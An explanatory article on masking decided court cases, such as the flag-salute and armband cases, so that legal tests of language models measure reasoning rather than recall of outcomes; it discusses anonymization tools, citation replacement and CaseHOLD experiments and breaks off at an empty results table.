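# Masking decided court cases so that language models cannot answer from memory

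## Why a model may already know how a decided case ended

Masking a court case means deleting or replacing text that could identify the case to a language model. Researchers do this when they want to use cases as test questions. Language models are trained on enormous collections of text, which can include public court judgments and, for famous cases, decades of news stories, textbook chapters and student notes. A model trained on this material may answer a question about the case by repeating the court's answer from memory, without any legal reasoning.

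This matters for tests of whether an AI system will abide by a constitution, the text that limits a government's powers and sets out people's rights against it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) argues for testing AI systems on law because such tests can show where a system breaks the law or applies legal principles badly. One common way to build a constitutional test is to describe a dispute that a court has already decided and ask the model the question the judges faced, such as whether a school violated its pupils' freedom of speech. The description and question form one test item, and researchers score the model's answer using the court's ruling as the answer key.

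Court rulings make attractive answer keys because judges have already heard both sides, given reasons, and reached a result that often fits in one word. Writing legal questions from scratch takes far more work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) needed five workshops, a legal team and three specialist evaluators to produce 1,042 questions, 93% of which went through at least one round of editing before approval. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), by contrast, asked models how they would have voted in 1,749 US Supreme Court cases and took the justices' votes on 1,398 of them from an existing database.

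A ruling can become outdated as an answer key, though. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) draws on a list of 236 pairs of cases in which the Supreme Court explicitly overruled its own earlier decisions. If a test question is based on one of those earlier decisions, a model that correctly states current law is marked wrong.

Much of the evidence on masking comes from a related research task called legal judgment prediction, in which a model receives a description of a case and predicts the court's decision. The court has usually ruled before the researchers start, so the ruling may be in the model's training data.

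### What a judgment contains

*Tinker v. Des Moines* is a 1969 case about pupils suspended from school for wearing black armbands to protest the Vietnam War. The table lists the parts of the case and what a test maker normally does with each.

| Part of the judgment | In *Tinker* | Does it reach the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Caption (parties, court, date) | Tinker v. Des Moines Independent Community School District, US Supreme Court, 24 February 1969 | Often, unless somebody masks it |
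| Docket number and reporter citation | No. 21; 393 U.S. 503 | Often, unless somebody masks them |
| Syllabus (an official summary) | A short account of the dispute and the holding | No, since it contains the answer |
| Facts | The armbands, a ban that principals adopted days earlier, the suspensions | Yes; an item needs them |
| Procedural history | The trial court sided with the schools; the appeals court split evenly, which left that result standing | Sometimes |
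| Cited authority | Earlier rulings, among them a 1943 case on compulsory flag salutes | Sometimes |
| Reasoning | Why fear of a disturbance was not enough to justify the ban | No |
| Order | Reversed and remanded | No; it supplies the answer key |

The division is less clean than it looks in the table. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) followed the standard pattern in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, giving a model the facts and the legal framework and withholding the court's assessment. But a court writes up the facts after hearing the arguments, usually knowing how it will decide, and its choice of which facts to mention can favour that result. Procedural history is also hard to classify. It helps to identify the case, but nobody can say whether a court should affirm or reverse without knowing what the lower court did.

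### Four ways to the right answer

Suppose a model reads the armband facts and answers that the school violated the First Amendment. The answer matches the key. The model could have arrived there in any of these ways:

1. It applied the law on free speech to what the pupils and the school did.
2. It recognized *Tinker* and recalled that the pupils won.
3. It picked up an outcome cue, meaning wording that gives away the result without identifying the case. A leftover sentence from the reasoning, calling the protest silent and passive, would do.
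4. It guessed the commoner result.

Researchers want to measure the application of law. The score counts all four alike.

A model can score surprisingly well by guessing. In the European human rights cases that Raina and colleagues used, a program that always answered "violation" would have scored 77%. Cues can help just as much. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) reports classification tasks, made from court registries, in which the issuing court largely determines the label.

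It is hard to tell from a model's score how it reached its answers. In *CaseFacts*, Putta, Devasier and Li (2026) turned expert summaries of 3,299 Supreme Court cases into plain-language claims about the law. They asked GPT-4o, without web search, to label each claim as supported, refuted or overruled, and to pick the cases behind its label from a list of all 3,299 names. The model labelled 68% of the claims correctly but scored 0.31 out of 1 for finding the right cases, so it was often correct without being able to identify the authority. It may have known the general rule, partly remembered the case, or guessed. Always answering "supported" would have scored 56%, because that was the right label for 280 of the 500 test claims.

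Case law poses a further difficulty of its own, because decided cases become part of the law. A lawyer who reads the armband facts today would say that a school may restrict pupils' speech when it threatens substantial disruption, a rule that comes from *Tinker* itself. A model that reasons the same way is applying current law, but it is also relying on the decision it is being tested on. The justices in 1969 had to work from older cases. Masking may keep the model from recognizing the case as *Tinker*, but it doesn't remove the rule the model learned in training.

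### Recognition, recall and the knowledge cutoff

Recognition means that the model can tell which real case the text describes. Recall means that it draws on what it learned about that case in training, especially the outcome. The two tend to occur together for landmark cases, but they can also occur separately. A masked test needs to distinguish them because only recall gives the model the answer.

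A model can recognize a case without being able to recall its outcome. This is clearest when the ruling came after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B has a published cutoff of December 2023. In November 2023, the Supreme Court heard argument in *United States v. Rahimi*, on whether the government may bar people under domestic-violence restraining orders from having guns. It ruled in June 2024. The model's training data could have included the lower court's opinion, the briefs and the press coverage, so the model could easily recognize the case but could not recall the ruling. It might predict the outcome less accurately than a model with no training data about the dispute, since the lower court had struck the ban down and the Supreme Court reversed.

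A model may also have learned a dispute's outcome along with its facts, yet fail to name the case when asked. A wrong guess at the name is therefore weak evidence that the model is working from the law alone.

Researchers disagree about how much this inflates legal scores. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) hypothesizes that the strong legal results of recent models come partly from test material in their training data. If models were answering from memory, those with a training cutoff before the recent decisions should show a bigger drop on them than other models do. *Multi-Legal-Bench* tested for this difference and did not find it. Two models that could not have seen any decision from 2025 lost 2.4 and 2.1 percentage points on the newer material, while the seven others lost between 0.3 and 3.0. This is reassuring about ordinary decisions in a court registry, but it is much weaker evidence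 about landmark constitutional cases, which people have quoted, summarized and taught thousands of times.

### Which cases models know best

The first large study of what models know about named US cases found a pattern that is still useful, though its error rates are now mainly of historical interest. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) drew 5,000 published cases from each level of the federal courts (the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals and the district courts). They gave four models the name of a case, usually with its citation, and asked up to fourteen kinds of question, from whether the case exists to what it held. Where they could check answers against records, GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2, the weakest, 88%.

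All four models did best on the Supreme Court and worst on the district courts. Some of that gap comes from the design, since a citation to the series that prints only Supreme Court decisions reveals the answer when the question is which court decided the case. The citation doesn't reveal the answer to other questions, such as who wrote the majority opinion, which GPT-4 got wrong for 80% of Supreme Court cases and 95% of appeals cases.

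Dahl and colleagues ranked Supreme Court cases by prominence, measured by their place in the network of citations between judgments. For every model except Llama 2, errors fell steeply once a case passed roughly the 90th percentile. The models did best on decisions from 1953 to 1969 and worst on the oldest and newest cases.

A test maker who picks constitutional cases for their importance is also picking the ones that models know best. These include *Tinker* and many of the other cases that a test maker would think of first.

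The same study is good evidence that a model can know which case it is being asked about without knowing the outcome. The models were given the case name, but when asked whether the court had affirmed or reversed, GPT-4 was wrong for 40% of Supreme Court cases and 49% of appeals cases. Random guessing would be wrong for 50%. Knowing the name therefore helped a 2024 model little with an ordinary case, although the question is a slightly unfair measure of recall, because a model could remember who won and still not know which side the lower court had favoured.

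The strongest current models can often identify how a prominent case was decided. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, found that they pick the right holding from a bare citation in about three of four items, against a chance rate of one in five. In an earlier, smaller test, SCOTUSblog's *ChatGPT and the Supreme Court, two years later* (March 2025) put 50 questions about the Court to three newer models. They got 29, 36 and 45 right, compared with 21 for the 2023 version of ChatGPT. Those questions covered the Court's history and procedure as well as its rulings, so the scores measure familiarity with the Court more than recall of outcomes.

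Newer models also seem to recall less prominent cases. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, had eight generations of ChatGPT models draft legal documents and looked up every case they cited. GPT-3.5 cited landmark cases, which had themselves been cited a median of more than 500 times. For GPT-4o models, the median went as low as 105. The share of false citations fell from around 25% with early models to 1.23% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. Test makers can no longer rely on moderately obscure cases to prevent answers from memory, though what a model recalls may be wrong.

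Later evidence on the effect of a case's age is less clear. Zhang and colleagues gave models the full text of an overruling decision and asked which earlier case it had overruled. GPT-5 was right for 82% of decisions from 1954 to 2025 and for 35% of those from 1810 to 1881. Because the models had the text, the gap may reflect difficulty with nineteenth-century prose more than a failure to remember the cases, and the early group has only 17 pairs. The modern group spans seventy years, which is too wide to show whether models still do worse on the newest cases.

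Models' knowledge of cases is even more uneven outside the United States. Manrique and colleagues tested 15 current models on Colombian law without web access. The best model got 90.5% of multiple-choice questions right, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness on free-text answers. The models did better on questions of medium complexity than on the supposedly easy ones, which include naming the judge who decided a case. A test maker has to measure how much a model remembers about cases separately for each country.

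### Hiding a person and hiding a case

Courts removed names from judgments to protect people long before anyone tested a language model on them. Masking for privacy has to stop readers from connecting the text with a person, while masking for a valid test has to stop the model from connecting it with a case. The same edit can serve both purposes. Putta and colleagues instructed the model that wrote their claims to leave out party names and dates, partly to keep the right case hard to find and partly to avoid exposing private individuals from old lawsuits.

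When a court publishes a judgment with initials in place of the applicant's name, that is the version that enters the training data. The initials may protect the applicant, but they do not hide the case from a model trained on that text.

Masking that stops a model from recognizing a case may still leave the people in it identifiable. A test maker might replace the town, the year and the citations with invented ones and find that the model no longer recognizes the case. But if the description still mentions a pupil's rare illness and her parents' small religious community, her neighbours will know who she is. Conversely, software that looks for people's names will leave in place some of the strongest clues to a case, such as the name of a government department or the title of the statute under challenge.

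## Choosing what to mask and finding it in the text

A judgment contains far more identifying detail than the names in its title. For *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (Pilán, Lison and colleagues, 2022), twelve law students marked 155,006 mentions of people, organizations, places, dates and similar details in the opening and the facts of 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. They decided whether each mention had to be masked to protect one named person. Only 4.4% of the mentions were direct identifiers, such as a full name or a case number. Another 63% were indirect identifiers, which point to the person only in combination. The students left the remaining 32% unmasked.

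A test maker cannot simply copy those decisions. The students assumed that outsiders do not have the judgment, but a language model may well have seen it in training. The students also had no reason to preserve a legal question, and they hid some details that a judge would need.

### Two flag-salute cases

Two U.S. Supreme Court cases with similar facts and opposite results show how much can go wrong. *Minersville School District v. Gobitis* (1940) concerned Lillian Gobitis, aged twelve, and her brother William, aged ten, who were expelled from their public school in Minersville, Pennsylvania, for refusing to salute the flag. They were Jehovah's Witnesses and believed that the Bible forbade it. The Court upheld the compulsory salute by 8 votes to 1. Three years later, in *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), it struck down another compulsory salute by 6 votes to 3,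 in a case involving the same religious objection and the same penalty. The Court hardly ever reverses itself that quickly, as the civics teaching site Annenberg Classroom points out.

The facts differ a little. West Virginia's rule came from a state board, not a local one, and the state could prosecute the parents of an expelled child, who faced a fine of up to $50 and up to 30 days in jail. But the Court overruled *Gobitis* rather than use these differences to explain the new result.

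### Names and numbers

The easiest decision is to mask party names. The name "Gobitis" identifies the case, and removing it doesn't change the legal question as long as the reader can still tell the pupils, their father and the school board apart. Sometimes a party's public standing matters legally. In US libel law, for example, a public official has to prove more than a private person does, so an item about a senator can omit her name but must still mention that she is a senator.

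A judge's name narrows down the court and the years. The procedural history of *Gobitis* mentions Judge Maris, who ruled for the children at trial, and his name is a good clue if the model has learned where he sat. The law doesn't depend on him, so masking his name loses nothing. Lawyers' names can also be clues. Hayden Covington worked on the pupils' side in both flag-salute cases, so his name points to litigation by Jehovah's Witnesses. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) includes masking instructions for court cases that replace such names with descriptions like "a lawyer practising in" an unnamed town.

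Docket numbers contain no law either, though parts of them can be informative. A Swiss file number such as 4A_375/2021 ends in the year, and *Anonymity at Risk?* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023) used such numbers to match rulings with newspaper articles. Dutch judgments carry a European Case Law Identifier, a standard reference number that includes a code for the court. *Multi-Legal-Bench* masked that code because the issuing court was the answer to the question, but deliberately left in Lithuanian case-number prefixes that correlate with the right label. A constitutional test needs none of this information, so its maker should delete the whole number. Removing citations to earlier cases is harder to justify because they show which law the court relied on.

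### Dates and courts

Dates make up about a third of the mentions in the European judgments, and the students masked 90% of them. That is often too many for a test of legal reasoning. In one judgment, a microbiologist complained about how long the proceedings over his dismissal had taken, and nobody could say whether he was right without the dates. Replacing dates with intervals such as "six years later" would still show how long things took while revealing less.

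Dates also determine which law applied, and here intervals do not help. A paraphrase of the facts in *Gobitis* might read:

> In 1940 the US Supreme Court heard the case of Lillian Gobitis, 12, and her brother William, 10. The school board of Minersville, Pennsylvania, required pupils to salute the national flag every day. The children, who were Jehovah's Witnesses, refused because they believed the Bible forbids saluting a flag. They were expelled from the public school, and their father sued.

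A test maker who removes the names, the place, the date and the court gets this:

> A town's school board required pupils to salute the national flag every day. Two pupils refused because they believed their scripture forbade it. They were expelled from their public school, and their father sued. Did the expulsions violate the constitution?

The masked version reads well but has no single right answer. A judge following the Supreme Court would have held the expulsions constitutional between June 1940 and June 1943, and unconstitutional from 14 June 1943. With small changes the same paragraph would describe *Barnette*, so anyone who masked both cases would have two nearly identical items with opposite answers.

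Even with the date restored, the item must identify the kind of court deciding the case, though it can omit the court's name. Lower federal courts must follow the Supreme Court's precedents, while the Supreme Court may overrule its own. In 1942, a trial judge who followed precedent would have upheld the salute, but a Supreme Court justice could have voted to strike it down. The trial court in *Barnette* ruled for the pupils anyway, although *Gobitis* was still in force.

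One way to repair the item is to state the law in force and ask the model to apply it. For *Gobitis*, that means the law as it stood just before the ruling:

> Decide as a judge of the country's highest court, under these rules. The government may not punish religious belief. A religious objection does not excuse anyone from a valid law that applies to everybody and does not target a religion. In several short rulings, this court has already decided against pupils who refused a flag salute.

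The official answer, that the expulsions were constitutional, is now a reasonable result of applying the rules, but still not the only one. Two lower courts had ruled for the children, and Justice Harlan Stone argued in dissent that the state could teach loyalty without making children affirm something they did not believe. A model that agreed with Stone would be marked wrong despite understanding the case.

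This repair fails for *Barnette*. The law in force in early 1943 was *Gobitis*, and a model that applied it faithfully would give the answer that the U.S. Supreme Court rejected. The Court also changed the question. In *Gobitis*, it had assumed that the state could require a flag salute and considered only whether religious children deserved an exemption. In *Barnette*, it considered whether officials could force anyone to declare a belief. An item built on *Barnette* and set in its own time therefore tests whether a model would overrule a precedent rather than whether it can apply one.

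The simpler repair is to add a line such as "Answer under the US Constitution as courts interpret it today." *Barnette* still stands, so both items now have the same answer, and the test maker has to reverse the key for *Gobitis*. This version suits a test of whether an AI system will abide by the Constitution as it is now. As with *Tinker*, though, the model will probably already know the rule from *Barnette*.

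### Places, statutes and institutions

"Minersville" identifies the case because the town is in its title. "Pennsylvania" is a weaker clue. The country usually has to stay, because the reader needs to know whose constitution to apply, but a state's name matters only when its law is relevant. Pennsylvania required children of Lillian and William's age to attend school, so their parents had to pay for private schooling after the expulsion, but an item can mention the attendance requirement without naming the state. Pilán and colleagues found that people disagreed especially often about whether to mask organizations, including regional courts, whose names hint at where the applicant lives.

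Existing legal tests differ in what they mask. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) used 500 cases from the US courts of appeals and had a language model change all names of people and entities except states, countries and government agencies. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of simulated legal consultations, drops the parties' personal names from its US cases but keeps dates and statutory citations. In its Chinese cases, it also replaces streets, companies and banks with labels such as "Bank A". Both approaches preserve the legal question well, but they leave many clues that could help a capable model identify the case.

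A statute's title can identify a case almost as surely as a party's name. Anyone who reads that a widow challenged the Defense of Marriage Act before the US Supreme Court will think of *United States v. Windsor*. But the court often had to judge the statute's wording, so a sensible compromise is to delete the title and section number and keep the operative words. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* is more cautious about deletion and leaves named laws and conventions untouched unless they reveal the jurisdiction. Quoting a rule can also bring in text from an earlier opinion. West Virginia's Board of Education copied much of the preamble to its flag rule from the *Gobitis* opinion, so an item that quoted the preamble would include language from that case.

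Institutions need the most care, because a constitution mainly restrains the state. The Supreme Court said in *Barnette* that the Fourteenth Amendment protects people against the state and everything it creates, including boards of education. If a test maker replaces "the school board" with "the organization" and "public school" with "school", the model can no longer tell whether a public school or a private academy expelled the pupils, and the First Amendment does not bind private academies.

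Which part of the state acted can also matter. In *Gobitis*, the U.S. Supreme Court treated the local rule as if Pennsylvania's legislature had ordered the salute, then declined to second-guess the legislature. An item that said only "the authorities" would lose that step of the argument. The loss is worse in a case about the separation of powers. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Court held that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. Replacing "the president" with "the government" would remove the legal question from that case.

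The masked text should therefore keep the office and remove the officeholder's name. An agency's name can sometimes be replaced with a description of its function. In *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025), a study of financial texts, a model replaces "SEC" (the US Securities and Exchange Commission) with "the regulatory body". That description would be enough for a case about free speech but too vague for one about the president's power to dismiss officials, where the item would have to explain who appoints the agency's leaders and for how long.

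### What to put in place of the identifier

A test maker can remove a chosen detail in several ways. The table shows each one applied to the sentence "In 1940 the Court heard the case of Lillian Gobitis of Minersville."

| Edit | Result | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The Court heard the case. | The reader cannot see that anything is missing |
| Blank token | In BLANK the Court heard the case of BLANK of BLANK. | All people and places look alike |
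| Numbered placeholder | In DATE-1 the Court heard the case of PERSON-1 of PLACE-1. | The text keeps people apart but loses what the names conveyed |
| Role label | The Court heard the case of the older pupil. | Some labels reveal who won in the court below |
| Fictitious substitute | In 1940 the Court heard the case of Nora Pellam of Harlow Creek. | An invented name can suggest facts that are not in the case |
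| Broader category | In the 1940s the Court heard the case of a girl from a town in Pennsylvania. | The category may be too wide for the legal question |

The category "the 1940s" is too wide because it covers both flag-salute rulings. Changing "1943" to "the 1940s" hides which of two opposite rules applied, as well as the year. A period works only if the relevant law stayed the same throughout.

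Role labels suit legal texts, where often only the roles matter, but "the pupil" is safer than a procedural title such as "the petitioner", which can be a weak clue to the outcome. The school district is the petitioner in *Gobitis*, which means it had lost in the court below, and the Supreme Court reverses more often than it affirms. "The applicant", the usual label at the European Court of Human Rights, gives no such clue because every case there is brought by one.

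Fictitious names read most naturally, but an ordinary surname may suggest a religion or national origin, or belong to a party in another well-known case. For cases it anonymizes, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) avoids this with a program that splits words into syllables and recombines them at random into names that usually do not exist. A test maker can use the same method but needs new names, because the court publishes the ones it generates.

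Inventing facts is riskier than inventing names. Pilán and colleagues argue that a replacement should be less specific than the original but still true, so "bronchitis" may become "respiratory disease" but not some other illness. By the same logic, "Jehovah's Witnesses" can become "a small religious group" but not "Quakers", because that would change the group's beliefs, which a court might have to consider.

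*On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) compared how several such edits affect the answers of GPT-4o mini, a small and by now old model. One test was MuSR, a set of long invented stories, such as murder mysteries, with questions that take several steps to answer. The model scored 0.73 out of 1 on the original stories, 0.70 with numbered placeholders, 0.58 when every name of the same kind got the same category label, and 0.52 with a uniform blank.

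The stories are fiction, so the drop does not come from losing recall of a real case. Part of it may come from the scoring, because the scoring program needed the original names and could restore them from numbered placeholders but not from blanks. The ranking is still plausible, because the stories contain on average about nine different names and other identifying details, and a reader who sees the same blank for all of them cannot follow who did what.

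Hiding only part of a name, as in "Lo****" for London, also preserved the score on these stories. But this method is useless for a masked test, because "Gob****" hides little from a model that knows the case. Telling the model that the text was anonymized made no consistent difference.

The same study shows that masking numbers can remove information needed to answer a question. One question gave the price of a euro as $1.36 on one day and $1.40 on the next, and asked what had happened to the currency. With both amounts masked, the model wrongly concluded that the euro had fallen. The same problem can arise in constitutional cases. Whether a fine is excessive depends on its size, so a test maker who masks a $50 fine by default may delete the fact that decides the case.

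### Finding every mention

The simplest tool for finding these details is a pattern rule, which searches for text of a certain shape, such as "No." followed by digits or a month followed by a day and a year. Rules take little computation and reliably find text that fits the pattern, but they miss everything else. A rule that searches for "Gobitis" will miss "Gobitas", the family's real name. A court clerk misspelled it, according to Middle Tennessee State University's online reference work on the First Amendment.

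Trained entity recognizers learn from labelled examples to spot people, places, organizations and dates by their context. Pilán and colleagues tested several of them on the European judgments, counting an identifier as hidden only if the program masked every mention of it. Presidio, a privacy tool from Microsoft, hid 46% of the direct identifiers. It missed all the case numbers because it hadn't been trained to find them. A general-purpose recognizer hid 94%, partly because the case numbers happened to fit one of its categories.

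That recognizer also masked far too much. More than half of the details it removed could have stayed, and it removed references to laws, which would ruin many constitutional items. A program trained on the students' own decisions did much better. In the test set, it hid every direct identifier and 92% of the indirect ones, and about 84% of the words it masked needed masking. A test maker who has a few hundred carefully masked judgments from the right court can therefore expect better results from a program trained on them than from a general privacy tool.

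Anonymization tools built on language models generally handle unusual wording better than entity recognizers do, as Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *RAT-Bench*. They generated texts about fictional US residents with realistic census details, ran twelve anonymization tools on the texts, and had a language model try to identify each person. On average, the risk of identification was 44% when the details appeared in their usual form and 69% when they did not. Most tools of both kinds did little to hide details that the text only implied. The study tested the identification of people, not court cases, but the weakness with implied details probably applies to cases too, because the facts of a case can identify it without any names.

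A language model can also follow an instruction such as "keep the office but remove the officeholder", which a standard recognizer cannot. But it may also drop a fact that matters, or recognize the case and let its knowledge of the result affect its wording. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* tried to prevent this by instructing the model not to hint at how the court had ruled. *Anonymization and Information Loss* tests whether a model can still identify the source from the masked text and, if it can, has the model paraphrase the text.

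### The Swiss court's software

The Swiss Federal Supreme Court combines several of these methods. It handles about 7,000 cases a year and removes personal details from its rulings before publishing them. When a paralegal opens a ruling in the court's program, Anom2, it lists terms that probably need masking and suggests a replacement for each. The paralegal makes the final decision. Anom2 finds the terms using pattern rules, a trained recognizer that processes one sentence at a time, and an analysis of the ruling's header, where the parties' names and addresses appear.

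In *Automatic Anonymization of Swiss Federal Supreme Court Rulings*, Niklaus, Mamié and colleagues (2023) tried to improve the recognizer. They had 119,156 rulings in German, French and Italian in which paralegals had already marked what to hide, so they could measure what share of it a program found. Engineers call this share recall, but "detection rate" avoids confusion with a model's recall of a case. A general multilingual recognizer had a detection rate of 83.8%, and one that was first trained on Swiss legal text reached 92.6%. Nyffenegger and colleagues give these figures as 83% and 93%.

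The improvement seems to depend on training with the right country's law. A recognizer trained on legal text in many languages found 82.0%, slightly less than the general one. Separate legal models for German, French and Italian beat their general counterparts by less than two percentage points. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

Software that detects 93% of name mentions can still leave a case identifiable, because a judgment may repeat a party's name dozens of times and one remaining mention of a name like "Gobitis" is enough to identify the case. Suppose that a name occurs 40 times and the software has a 7% chance of missing each mention. On average, it leaves 40 × 0.07 = 2.8 mentions in the text. If the misses are independent, the chance that it leaves none is 0.93 to the power of 40, or about 5%.

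The Swiss software would not behave exactly like this, because its detection rate covers everything the paralegals hid, not only names, and because real misses tend to cluster. For example, a program might always find "Mr Gobitis" but always miss "the Gobitis children".

Anom2 uses a simple remedy, which is to replace a term throughout the document once the program has found it anywhere. With this rule, the general recognizer's detection rate rose to 95.0% and the Swiss one's to 94.9%, so the special training no longer gave any advantage. The rule also causes more unnecessary masking. For the Swiss recognizer, the share of masked terms that needed masking fell from 92% to 83%. For example, "Zurich" needs masking when it is part of the name Zurich Insurance Group, but not when it means the city.

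Replacing a term everywhere does not catch its variants. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) describes a tool for arbitration documents that works out which expressions refer to the same party, then gives them all the same substitute. A test maker can do much of this by hand and, unlike privacy software, knows which case it is. The names of the parties, lawyers and judges are in the official report. It takes a few minutes to list them with their variants and search the masked text for each.

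*Multi-Legal-Bench* ran a check of this kind on words that gave away the answer. In one Dutch task, a program that only searched for the names of the possible answers got 96.5% of the items right before masking. After masking, it got 51.2%, no better than always choosing the most common answer. The masking removed between 6 and 10 occurrences per document on average, so someone reading quickly might well have missed some.

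People still need to check for details that nobody thought to list, though reviewers are not a perfect standard either. The law students in Pilán and colleagues' study started from software suggestions and still had to add 18% of the mentions themselves. When several students worked on the same judgment, they agreed on whether a detail was a direct identifier, an indirect one or harmless in only about two thirds of the marked passages. Some of that disagreement is legitimate, since hiding either the town or the occupation may be enough. Masking and checking took 22 minutes per case on average, so a 200-item test would take about 73 hours.

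## Stripping or replacing citations

A citation in a judgment, such as "West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette, 319 U.S. 624 (1943)", shows a judge that an earlier court settled a point and where to find the ruling, in this case volume 319 of the U.S. Reports at page 624. It can also lead a language model to recall what it learned about *Barnette* in training, including who won.

Statute numbers can also lead models to add details from memory. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models recent decisions of New York's highest court and asked whether the text supported short claims about them. One decision mentioned a violation of "Vehicle and Traffic Law § 600 (2) (a)" without describing the offence. Models often accepted the claim that the case involved leaving the scene of an injury accident. That is the offence the statute covers, but the models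 must have recalled this from memory.

In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) sorted the case citations in US court opinions and legal briefs and found that about 70% offer a case as direct support for a legal rule. The rest record procedural history, add background or cite contrary authority. A procedural citation usually refers to an earlier ruling in the same dispute, so it identifies the case. A test maker can replace it with a description of what the lower court decided. It is harder to decide what to do with citations that directly support a legal rule than with the others.

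### Four ways to edit a citation

Suppose an item based on *Tinker*, the armband case, includes this sentence: "The pupils said the ban was unlawful under West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette, 319 U.S. 624 (1943)."

| Edit | Result | What the reader still learns about the law |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The pupils said the ban was unlawful. | Nothing |
| Marker | The pupils said the ban was unlawful under [citation omitted]. | Some authority exists |
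| Fictitious citation | The pupils said the ban was unlawful under Orne v. Harlow Creek School District, 999 U.S. 412 (1944). | The Supreme Court decided something about a school district |
| Rule in words | The pupils said the ban was unlawful under an earlier ruling of this court that officials may not force anyone to declare a belief. | What the court had decided |

The differences matter most when the answer depends on controlling precedent, an earlier ruling that binds the court. Deleting the citation makes it look as if no court has ruled on the issue before. A model may then reason from first principles and reach a result that the precedent rules out, or it may recall the precedent from memory, which the masking was meant to prevent.

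A marker at least shows the reader that something is missing, but not what, so a model applying the law still has to guess.

Fictitious citations read naturally and do little harm if the sentence around them already states the rule. But in this example the citation was the only statement of the rule, and the invented one refers to no actual law. A model with web search could also discover that the case doesn't exist. A plausible volume and page may belong to a real case, so the example uses volume 999, which the U.S. Reports have not reached. An invented year can make an overruled precedent seem later than the one that overruled it.

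Only replacing the citation with a statement of the rule keeps the legal question intact, and this takes the most skill. *Barnette* could stand for "officials may not force anyone to declare a belief" or for "schools must respect their pupils' freedom of speech", and the second version nearly decides the armband case. The test maker should choose wording that both sides could have accepted at the time and name the kind of court that made the rule. The wording should also avoid famous phrases, such as the "fixed star" sentence from *Barnette*, because they identify the case just as the citation did.

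Even when an item states a rule well, a model may answer from memory instead of from the text provided. Demir and Canbaz found that reliance on remembered law was a recurring cause of error in the 27 claims that at least six of their seven models got wrong. This is a particular risk for items that state a rule the courts have since abandoned, such as the one in *Gobitis*.

### CaseHOLD

Most of the measurements come from CaseHOLD, a set of 53,137 multiple-choice questions that Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2021) introduced in *When Does Pretraining Help?*. A holding is the legal rule a court establishes by applying the law to the facts of a case. When US judges cite a case, they often add its holding in brackets, beginning with the word "holding". Zheng and colleagues replaced these bracketed holdings in court opinions with a marker. The model reads the surrounding passage, which averages 136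 words and includes the citation, and picks the missing holding from five options. The four wrong options are similarly worded holdings from other citations. A law student got 94% right on a pilot version.

One published example comes from a dispute over restaurants and products that used the name Del Monico's. The passage argues that the name would confuse consumers, then cites *CommScope v. CommScope*. The correct option describes a company whose registered name was confusingly similar to the "CommScope trademark". A model could choose this option because the option fits the argument or because the model remembers the case. It could also match the word "CommScope" in the citation to the same word in the option, which takes neither legal reasoning nor memory of the case.

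Zheng and colleagues wanted the task to reward knowledge of case names and their holdings, as a law school exam might, whereas a masked test is designed not to reward that knowledge.

### Replacing every citation with a fictitious one

Arvin (2025), in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, asked whether models do well on CaseHOLD because they remember the cited cases. GPT-4o mini first rewrote the passages under these instructions:

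- Replace each case name with a different but plausible one, and use the same replacement throughout.
- Change all the numbers in citations, including years and pages.
- Change the jurisdiction by switching to another series of law reports, but keep a valid legal format.
- Leave the marker, the punctuation, the legal reasoning and the basic sentence structure alone.

The median passage changed by 91 single-character edits, or roughly 10% of its text. When GPT-4o answered the questions again, its macro F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that is almost the same as accuracy on this task) fell from 0.744 to 0.728, and 88% of its answers stayed the same. Arvin took this as some assurance that the model was not reciting memorized case law, but called the experiment "not conclusive".

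The 88% is hard to interpret without knowing how many answers would change from rewording the passages while keeping the citations. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) provide a rough comparison in *Cited but Not Consulted*, using European human rights cases. When they reworded the question without changing its meaning, five fairly small models changed between 14% and 23% of their verdicts. The 12% of answers that changed in Arvin's test could be ordinary instability of this kind. Many of the changes must have cancelled out, since the score fell by less than two points.

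In a before-and-after passage that Arvin published, the rewriting model changed *In re Allstate* to *In re Nationwide* but left a long quotation from the Allstate opinion word for word, along with the section numbers of the statute in dispute. A model that had learned the opinion could still recognize it.

The rewriter also invented a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, and cited it to a series that prints state court decisions. This hardly matters when the task is to pick a holding, but in a constitutional item, switching the series can change which court the ruling comes from, and therefore whether it binds the court hearing the case.

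### Four versions of the same passage

In October 2026, Demir repeated this test on newer models and added two conditions. GPT-6 Luna rewrote 500 randomly chosen passages. An automatic check rejected 76 rewrites that had changed too much of the text and 18 in which it could not find the cited case's citation. Ten models then answered the remaining 406 items in four versions. The first used the original passage, the second had fictitious case names and citations throughout, and the third had "[citation omitted]" in place of the cited case's citation. The fourth gave the model only the cited case's citation and the five options.

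The table ranks the models by the share of items they got right from the citation alone, where guessing would score 20%. The last two columns show how many percentage points accuracy fell after each edit, compared with the original passage. Jev, pplx-decider, d1-ultra and GPT-6 Luna Decisions are decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text.

| Model | Right from the citation alone (%) | Right with the original passage (%) | Points lost with fictitious citations | Points lost with the citation removed |
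|---|---|---|---|---|
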